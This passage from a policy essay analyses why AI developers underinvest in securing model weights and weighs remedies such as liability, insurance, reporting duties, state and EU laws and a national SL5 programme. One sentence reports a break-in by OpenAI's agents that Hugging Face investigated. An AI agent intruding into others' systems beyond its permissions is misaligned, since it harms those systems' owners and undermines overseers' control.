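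Security has the opposite effect once one side is ahead. If the leader's models are easy to steal, its rival can have each new model as soon as it is ready, so the leader has no lead to use for a pause. With secure models and a four-month lead, it could pause twice for six weeks, as Anthropic did once in late 2026, and still be about five weeks ahead. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument, but a lead only gives a company time for safety and doesn't make it use that time. A single company also has a further problem, because its closest rivals are usually other American developers. Better security protects its lead from foreign theft but doesn't stop a domestic competitor from overtaking it during a pause.

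Security may increase the temptation to race before anyone has won and reduce the pressure to race afterwards. Which effect is larger depends on how well the racers can see who is ahead, how much the leader cares about safety, and whether a rival that cannot steal the model will try to sabotage it instead. Nobody has good estimates of these factors.

#### Concentrated power

*Hot Take* describes a secure world in which one winner dominates. That would be concerning even if nobody races. A company or government with much better AI than everyone else could use it against competitors, other countries or its own citizens, whereas theft would at least spread the technology.

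However, theft spreads power to whoever is best at stealing. A successful operation by an intelligence service gives the model to one more government, but not to hospitals, small companies or poorer countries. Publishing the weights spreads power far more widely. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, defended open models in a July 2026 letter, partly because defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face used open models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on closed models had blocked some of its work. But anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, and Amodei disputes that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. People can reasonably disagree about whether to publish a particular model, but if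 its developer keeps it closed because it is dangerous, a secret theft exposes the public to that danger without giving them access to the model.

The post acknowledges that its argument leaves out misuse, and that the case for more security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about that. The racing argument therefore works best as a warning about strategy between states. It could justify weak security only if strong security did more harm by intensifying the race than it prevented by stopping thefts, and a developer that saves money on security usually hasn't made that comparison.

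### What slower research costs everyone else

If AI leads to better medicines or cheaper energy, people lose something when security measures delay them. Decisions about security spending should account for that loss as well as the harm from theft, but people who argue for strong security tend to leave it out.

In the earlier example of five developers, strong security at all of them cost $25 billion and lowered society's expected loss by about $112 billion. If those are annual figures, the net gain is about $87 billion a year before counting lost research time. If security slowed the whole industry by 10 percent, each year of the slowdown would delay later progress by a tenth of a year. Security would then do more harm than good if a full year's delay cost society more than about $870 billion.

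| Slowdown of the whole industry | Cost of a year's delay above which security does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | $4.3 trillion |
| 5 percent | $1.7 trillion |
| 10 percent | $870 billion |
| 30 percent | $290 billion |

The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so $870 billion is less than 1 percent of annual output. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine and economic growth could easily believe that a year's delay would cost more than that. On these figures, delayed benefits are a serious objection to any security measure that slows all research by a tenth.

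The figures are invented, though, and the result depends heavily on the harm from a theft, which the example puts at $200 billion. If the harm were $2 trillion, the threshold for a 10 percent slowdown would rise to about $11 trillion. People who expect AI to bring enormous benefits usually also think it will be powerful enough to do enormous harm in the wrong hands, so they can't raise the estimate of the benefits without also raising the estimate of the harm.

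Delays at the frontier may also affect the public less strongly, because hospitals and companies take years to adopt a new tool, and many have yet to make good use of the models they can already buy. The strictest rules in the SL5 draft apply to direct work with the newest weights, so much other research could continue at nearly the same speed.

#### The national lead

For a government, the main drawback of slower research may be a smaller lead over a rival country. Strong security that slows research by 10 percent shortens the lead by 1.2 months a year. If the lead is four months and a theft would erase it, the security has to reduce the yearly chance of theft by at least 30 percentage points to make up for the delay. With a lead of 12 months, 10 points would be enough. The real thresholds are probably somewhat higher, because a developer can rebuild part of its lead after a theft by training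 newer models but can't recover the lost research time.

This is a strong argument against expensive security when the lead is short and the security is unreliable. But it assumes that the followers keep their speed when the leader slows down. If the American agencies are right that Chinese companies build their models mainly by distilling American ones, slower progress in the United States would also slow progress in China, and the lead would shrink less than calculated.

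Neither kind of delay counts against the cheap measures that hardly slow research.

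## What would bring private and public interests closer?

A government that wants developers to protect their models better can make weak security more expensive for them, impose the same requirements on their rivals, or pay part of the cost. In the earlier all-or-nothing example, a developer refused a $5 billion security package that would have saved society $80 billion, because it would have lowered the developer's own expected loss by only $4 billion. Any of these remedies could reverse that decision. The laws that American states had passed by late 2026 do less than this, mostly requiring developers to publish a security plan but letting them decide how ambitious it should be.

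### Making weak security more expensive

#### Lawsuits by victims

If people harmed by the misuse of a stolen model could recover their losses from the developer that failed to guard it, the developer would bear those losses itself. The government would not need to know which security measures work best, because the developer would have a reason to find out.

However, the victims would have to prove a lot. Somebody first has to discover the theft. The victims of a cyberattack then have to show that the attackers used the stolen model and could not have done the same damage with a free one. Most of the evidence is probably on computers in another country. If the law holds developers responsible only for negligence, the victims must also show that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have. The developer can reply that no company could have kept out a foreign intelligence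 service. American courts sometimes hold that a stranger's deliberate crime relieves a careless company of responsibility, unless the company could have foreseen the crime. Anthropic would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen theft by a state, because it listed that risk in its S-1.

Suppose a theft has a 25 percent chance of becoming known, victims then have a 20 percent chance of tracing the harm to the stolen model, and a court then has a 50 percent chance of finding the developer negligent. The developer has a 2.5 percent chance of having to pay. A theft in the example costs outsiders $190 billion, so the developer's expected liability is $4.75 billion. Its other expected losses at that chance of discovery are $4 billion, which brings the total to $8.75 billion, still well below the $12.5 billion at which it would buy the package.

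If the law set a clear standard and automatically treated a developer that fell short of it as negligent, the last of the three probabilities would rise from 50 to almost 100 percent. The developer would then expect to pay about $9.5 billion in damages, bringing its total expected loss to $13.5 billion, so it would buy the package. Liability therefore works better when it supplements a binding standard than when it replaces one.

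Limited assets weaken liability further. With the same odds, a smaller developer worth $5 billion would expect to pay at most $250 million of the $190 billion in harm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer's carelessness causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages in proportion to the catastrophe risked, so the developer would pay while it still had the assets to do so. For stolen weights, though, someone would first have to sue over a theft that caused less harm, and no theft of frontier weights is publicly known.

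The new state laws do little to help victims sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the signed act, rules out a private right to sue over violations. In California, only the Attorney General can seek penalties. But neither law blocks an ordinary negligence suit, and a plaintiff could try to use a developer's failure to follow its security plan as evidence.

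#### Compulsory insurance and shared funds

If the law required every developer to insure against the harm a stolen model could do, even a small company would pay for the risk through its premiums. There is a precedent in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor operator has to buy private insurance, and if an accident at any plant costs more than the policy covers, all the operators have to contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together amount to about $16 billion. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

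A similar fund would make AI developers care more about their rivals' security. At present, a careful company may even gain if someone steals from a competitor. If it had to contribute to the damages, it would have reason to insist on inspections. However, the nuclear scheme caps the industry's payments, which leaves the public to pay for the largest disasters.

Insurance is least likely to cover attacks by states. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Such disruption is one of the harms people fear most from a stolen model. A government could promise to cover these losses above some amount, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002. It would have to charge careless developers more than careful ones, or the promise would weaken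 developers' incentive to be careful.

#### Reports to investors and governments

A duty to report thefts would make it harder for companies to keep them quiet. In the earlier example, a company's expected loss from a theft rose from $4 billion to $10 billion when the theft was certain to be discovered. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. But investors mainly care about a company's own losses, so the company might decide in good faith that it need not report a theft by a spy.

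State AI laws also leave out this kind of theft. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but unauthorised copying of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had stolen its newest model would not have to tell California until someone was harmed. The engrossed Illinois text has the same condition but a 72-hour deadline.

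Removing that condition would be an improvement, and reporting takes almost no research time. It would not be enough alone, because a company has to report only what it discovers and can discover less by monitoring less. A reporting duty therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring. Companies could also report to the government in confidence, which would reduce the damage to them and give them less reason not to look. But a confidential report puts less pressure on a company than a public one.

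Older rules about personal data suggest that disclosure has modest effects. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that American state laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches had cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. The comparison is loose because a developer has far fewer secrets to lose than a bank has customers.

Employees can reveal weaknesses that no incident has exposed yet. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share what it receives with their directors every quarter. These measures might have helped the people at OpenAI who say they warned its leaders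 for years. An ordinary researcher who notices sensitive code in an open folder still has to rely on older whistleblower laws, because the act's protection against retaliation covers only staff responsible for managing such risks.

Politicians can also press companies by asking questions. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, for example, wrote to five AI companies in September 2026. A single member of Congress cannot compel an answer, but a committee can issue subpoenas and hear sensitive testimony in private.

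### Making rivals bear the same cost

A security requirement that applies to every developer addresses competition directly. In the two-company game, both companies did better when both had strong security than when both had weak security, but a company that adopted strong security alone was at a disadvantage. A rule solves this problem only if it sets a level of security. If it only requires each company to have a plan, a company that plans for less security still gains an advantage over its rivals.

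#### Duties to publish a plan

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

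Those words cover both spies and dishonest employees, but they do not specify how capable an attacker the developer must stop. A company could comply fully by writing that it protects its weights against amateurs. The act also does not define "unreleased". The term could mean weights that the developer has not published, which would include almost every closed model, or only the weights of models not yet on sale.

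The definition of catastrophic risk excludes much of what a state might do with a stolen model. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a state's hackers supervised a stolen model while they attacked a power grid, the attack would appear to fall outside the definition. So would ordinary espionage and the loss of a country's lead in AI.

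The act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company that saved $5 billion by ignoring its own security plan would still save money unless the Attorney General proved at least 5,000 violations. The act also gives developers a reason to promise little, because it penalises them for breaking their own plans. A developer that finds its promises too expensive can change its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

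The act still has some value because it turns a developer's voluntary promise into a legal duty for as long as the promise stands, and forbids materially false statements about whether the developer keeps it. A developer that weakens its security commitments has to do so in public. But developers can black out parts of the published plan to protect their security, so rivals and the public may learn little about the defences.

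*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed that a national law go further than SB 53 by having federal agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. The group preferred New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the state's legislature had passed in June 2025. That version, published by the New York State Senate, required developers to describe reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access that could lead to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". None of the other state texts came as close to naming a well-resourced attacker.

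New York's governor signed that version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the original article. The law firm Davis Polk describes the result as more in line with California's law, since developers must publish frameworks that explain, among other things, their cybersecurity practices. The amended law applies from 1 January 2027.

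Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the signed act, like California's, requires a developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights. The Illinois act adds a requirement for an independent audit.

Under the engrossed bill, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and limit note-taking. These restrictions matter because a careless auditor could reveal details of the company's defences to a spy. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.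 A first violation of the act costs up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

Such an audit would improve on a company's own word and could help reassure rivals. But the auditor checks whether a developer has done what the act and its own framework require. If the framework promises SL2, the level that stops ordinary professional hackers, the developer can get a clean report even if a state is reading its files. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no such requirement.

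#### Duties to reach a level

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a level of security. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion, enough to affect its security budget.

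The word "adequate" does not specify a level of security. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 offers developers one way to comply. Signatories define a security goal stating which attackers their defences should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. It therefore has to cover states only if the developer expects attacks from them, but a developer that has told investors to expect such attacks can hardly leave states out. An appendix lists protective measures, which a developer may replace with others that achieve the same objectives.

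The code also exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This fits the earlier argument that theft matters less when a free model is as good.

| Law | Duty concerning model security | Attacker in mind | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Reach an "adequate" level | None in the article; non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers in the code | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
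| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan | "Internal or external parties" | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework that covers cybersecurity | "Sophisticated actors" in the 2025 version, since repealed | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish and follow a plan, with yearly audits | "Internal or external parties" in the engrossed bill | From January 2027; plan and audits from 2028 in the engrossed bill |

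New York may move from requiring developers to have security plans to requiring a minimum level of security. The amended RAISE Act gives broad powers to make and enforce rules to the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In May 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would require the department to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 (published by the New York State Senate).

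A stricter approach would require developers to get permission before training a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. Above a certain amount of computing power, a company could not start training until the regulator had verified the agreed security measures. This timing matters because a spy can steal a model months before its release, when a rule about products on sale would not yet protect it. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges that companies might use unapproved models internally and that the process could burden American developers. Even a short wait for approval could make a leading developer fall behind, though every competitor under the same regulator would have to wait too.

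#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. News reports describe commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported commitments do not set a level of protection against spies, and the accord has no legal force. It could still help a little if the auditors' findings reached the other signatories, because each company could then see whether its rivals were neglecting security. The accord does not cover foreign developers or American ones that did not sign.

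The federal government has also set up a voluntary regime for frontier models by executive order, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how much training computation brings a model under it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Voluntary rules suit a company that would have adopted the security anyway, but they do not help one that wants strong security and fears a rival will refuse it.

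### Lowering the cost of strong security

Public money can change a company's decision without any threat. The developer in the all-or-nothing example would pay up to $4 billion for the $5 billion package, so a subsidy of slightly more than $1 billion would persuade it. If it expected to lose only $4 billion from a theft, it would pay up to $1.6 billion, and the subsidy would have to exceed $3.4 billion. In either case, society would avoid $80 billion in expected harm. But a subsidy cannot restore lost research time, so a company that refuses strong security because it fears falling behind its rivals would also need them to accept the same delay.

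Public money also suits research that helps every developer, as Brundage argued. If one company paid to design a secure chip, for example, its competitors might later buy the same chip.

#### Nevo's national sprint

Sella Nevo's proposal for a national sprint towards SL5, published by the Institute for Progress, starts from the same two problems, externalities and competition. His example of an externality is a foreign power hiding a back door in an American AI system for use in a war. The back door would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to search for one.

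The White House's National Security Council and science office would lead the effort over the next two to three years. They would coordinate agencies including CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency; CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards; and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

| Area | Main steps | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Search AI companies' code for weaknesses, replace insecure parts, and prove mathematically that software behaves as intended | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
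| Hardware | Share government anti-tamper technology with chip makers, fund hardware that resists physical attack, and trace where components come from | CISA or CAISI, DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department |
| Staff | Develop screening for people with sensitive access, give guidance on access controls, and set up a channel for reporting threats | CISA, CAISI, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
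| Buildings | Study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, build small pilots, then build at full scale | CAISI, the Defense and Energy Departments |
| Continuing support | Attack the most important AI systems every quarter as a test, and share intelligence about threats | NSA, Cyber Command, the CIA and other intelligence agencies |

Nevo gives a budget only for full-scale secure data centres ("tens of billions"), and he does not give a date for each step. The government would coordinate the work for two to three years, but he does not promise an SL5 data centre by the end of that period, and RAND's earlier estimate of five years would make one unlikely. The pilots would run finished models but not train large new ones, so they could protect a dangerous model after training but not during it.

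A $30 billion secure data centre would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $200 billion theft by 15 percentage points. It would be well worth the money if a state were likely to attempt the theft and the building would stop it, but a very poor investment if spies could still get in through the staff.

Nevo wants the government to create what he calls optionality by developing the tools for SL5, so that developers could adopt them quickly, without requiring anyone to do so immediately. He argues that this would not in itself slow AI progress. It would also remove developers' best excuse, that the equipment doesn't exist. But the tools would protect nothing until developers used them, and a developer that adopted these slower tools alone would still fall behind its competitors. Nevo accepts that the government might later have to require or reward their use.

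#### What security specialists would do first

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people in industry, government and research which projects matter most. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for value for money. Several other projects in the top ten for importance would lower the cost of defence, such as confidential computing (fourth), joint public and private investment (sixth) and a tamper-proof device for holding model weights (eighth). The paper describes public investment as a way to pay for measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

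Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers and could profit if governments followed the advice. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The ranking is still the opinion of a small group, many of whom work on AI security.

Sharing intelligence is probably the cheapest of these projects. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is trying to recruit at a particular company, while the company sees only a friendly email. Nevo proposes speeding up security clearances for key employees so that they can receive such warnings. Companies also need to share information with the government. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 breach, though an intelligence agency might have been better able to judge who the intruder was. A company will share more if the government promises not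 to use its reports to punish it, but then the government can't use those reports to enforce a standard.

The specialists rank a national deterrence strategy as the most important measure. The government would state in advance how it would respond to a state that stole or sabotaged important AI systems. This is the only remedy here that aims to change whether a thief thinks the theft is worthwhile. It works only if the victim notices the theft, the government identifies the thief, and the thief believes the threat. States have spied on one another for centuries despite such threats, so deterrence is a supplement to good defences.

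### Passing an audit and stopping a spy

A company can meet every requirement of a security standard and still be easy to steal from. In September 2013, assessors certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. By mid-December, thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. Detailed rules can also go out of date, and AI companies change their systems faster than most regulators update their rules.

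Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, weigh detailed rules against broad principles. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies certainty, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues would mostly start with principles under close supervision and add more specific rules as regulators learn. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements, and that developers' interests differ from the public's. A company whose interests differ in this way has plenty of room to interpret a vague principle in a way that costs it little.

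A regulator could require a company to withstand a realistic test attack and let it decide how. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises that use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins, social engineering and a real employee's access. Ordinary commercial testers cannot fully imitate such attacks. Gekker and colleagues' interviewees ranked specifications for high-quality attack tests second for value for money. A failed test shows a company specific weaknesses to fix, but a pass is weaker evidence because testers have weeks and a real attacker may have years.

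Some simple rules help a little even if a company follows them grudgingly, such as requiring it to keep a list of every copy of the weights or to close the accounts of employees who leave. The danger is that a regulator presents such measures as protection against state attackers.

### Developers outside the rules

American and European rules do not bind every developer equally. Crowell & Moring notes that the three state laws, as written, cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. That should include most large foreign companies, but California would find it hard to inspect a data centre in China or collect a fine there. And once a company has published a model's weights, it no longer needs to protect them from theft.

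This objection is weaker for security than for many other AI rules. A state does not need to steal from developers it already controls. If foreign models are behind American ones, a theft from a poorly secured foreign company also exposes the public to a less capable model than a theft from a leading American company would. The objection becomes strong if a foreign developer catches up, because a thief could then steal a comparable model from that developer instead.

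Rules that slow only American companies also help their foreign competitors. A moderate slowdown would take years to erase the American lead, as calculated earlier, but a much greater one could do more harm than it prevented. Rules can limit that danger by applying the heaviest requirements only to the most capable models. Treaties could extend the rules to allies, whose companies compete for the same customers.

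### The state as partner

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, wants more secrecy for AI. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that publishing safety plans cannot stop Chinese espionage and that companies should not have to face a foreign state alone. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. Intermediate-risk models would need safety evaluations and published information, but their weights and new methods would be kept secret. The most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. He describes the government's spending as a co-investment that would strengthen the leading companies.

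He also supported a bill that would have the NSA write a security playbook for advanced AI. The playbook would give companies expert advice at little cost, but they would not have to follow it.

Arnold's strictest tier could undermine other remedies. If models and methods were state secrets, investors, journalists and most auditors could no longer find out how well a company protected them, and a whistleblower might commit a crime by speaking. Congress could supervise the programme in private, but it would depend on information from the agencies and companies it was supervising. Foreign citizens could lose access to the most important work.

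Government testers would also learn how to break into each company. Their records would be a valuable target, and agencies do lose such material. In 2017, criminals and states used a leaked NSA hacking tool in attacks that damaged hospitals and businesses around the world. An intelligence agency may also want to keep a flaw secret to exploit it abroad, while the developer needs to know about it to fix it. A civilian agency could run the tests instead and be required to report every flaw to the company, but it might lack the best attackers and their tools.

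Foreign customers who remember the Crypto AG affair might suspect that a developer with the NSA in its network would expose their data too. A larger concern is that the secure data centres could concentrate power. Nevo proposes that the government own them and private partners help run them, as at the Energy Department's laboratories. If these were the only buildings secure enough for the most capable models, the government could decide which companies used them and for what. A president could use such models against political opponents, and the companies that helped build the centres could gain an advantage over smaller competitors.

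These risks differ greatly between the proposals. Warnings about foreign spies and public research on secure chips give the state little control over anyone's model. Regular attack tests give it more, and owning the data centre gives it the most. A government could therefore start with the warnings and hardware research while legislators worked out who would control a state data centre. Nevo's plan does not require it to build one first.

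### Which remedy addresses which cause

The table matches each remedy to a cause of underinvestment and gives the main problem that would remain if a government adopted only that remedy.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Other people bear most of the harm | Thefts that nobody can trace, and damage greater than the company's assets |
| Compulsory insurance or a shared fund | A company cannot lose more than it is worth | State attacks that insurers refuse to cover |
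| Duty to report every known theft of weights | A company can keep a theft quiet | Thefts that the company never discovers |
| Whistleblower protection | Outsiders cannot see weak defences | Weaknesses that employees miss or accept |
| Published security plans | Companies can abandon promises unnoticed | Plans that promise too little |
| Binding security levels with realistic tests | A developer that slows down alone loses ground to rivals | Competitors outside the rules |
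| Public money for secure chips and buildings | Strong security costs a company more than it would save | Lost research time |
| Shared threat intelligence | Companies know less about spies than governments do | Companies that know of a threat and do not act |
| Deterrence | States risk little by stealing | Thieves who expect to stay hidden |
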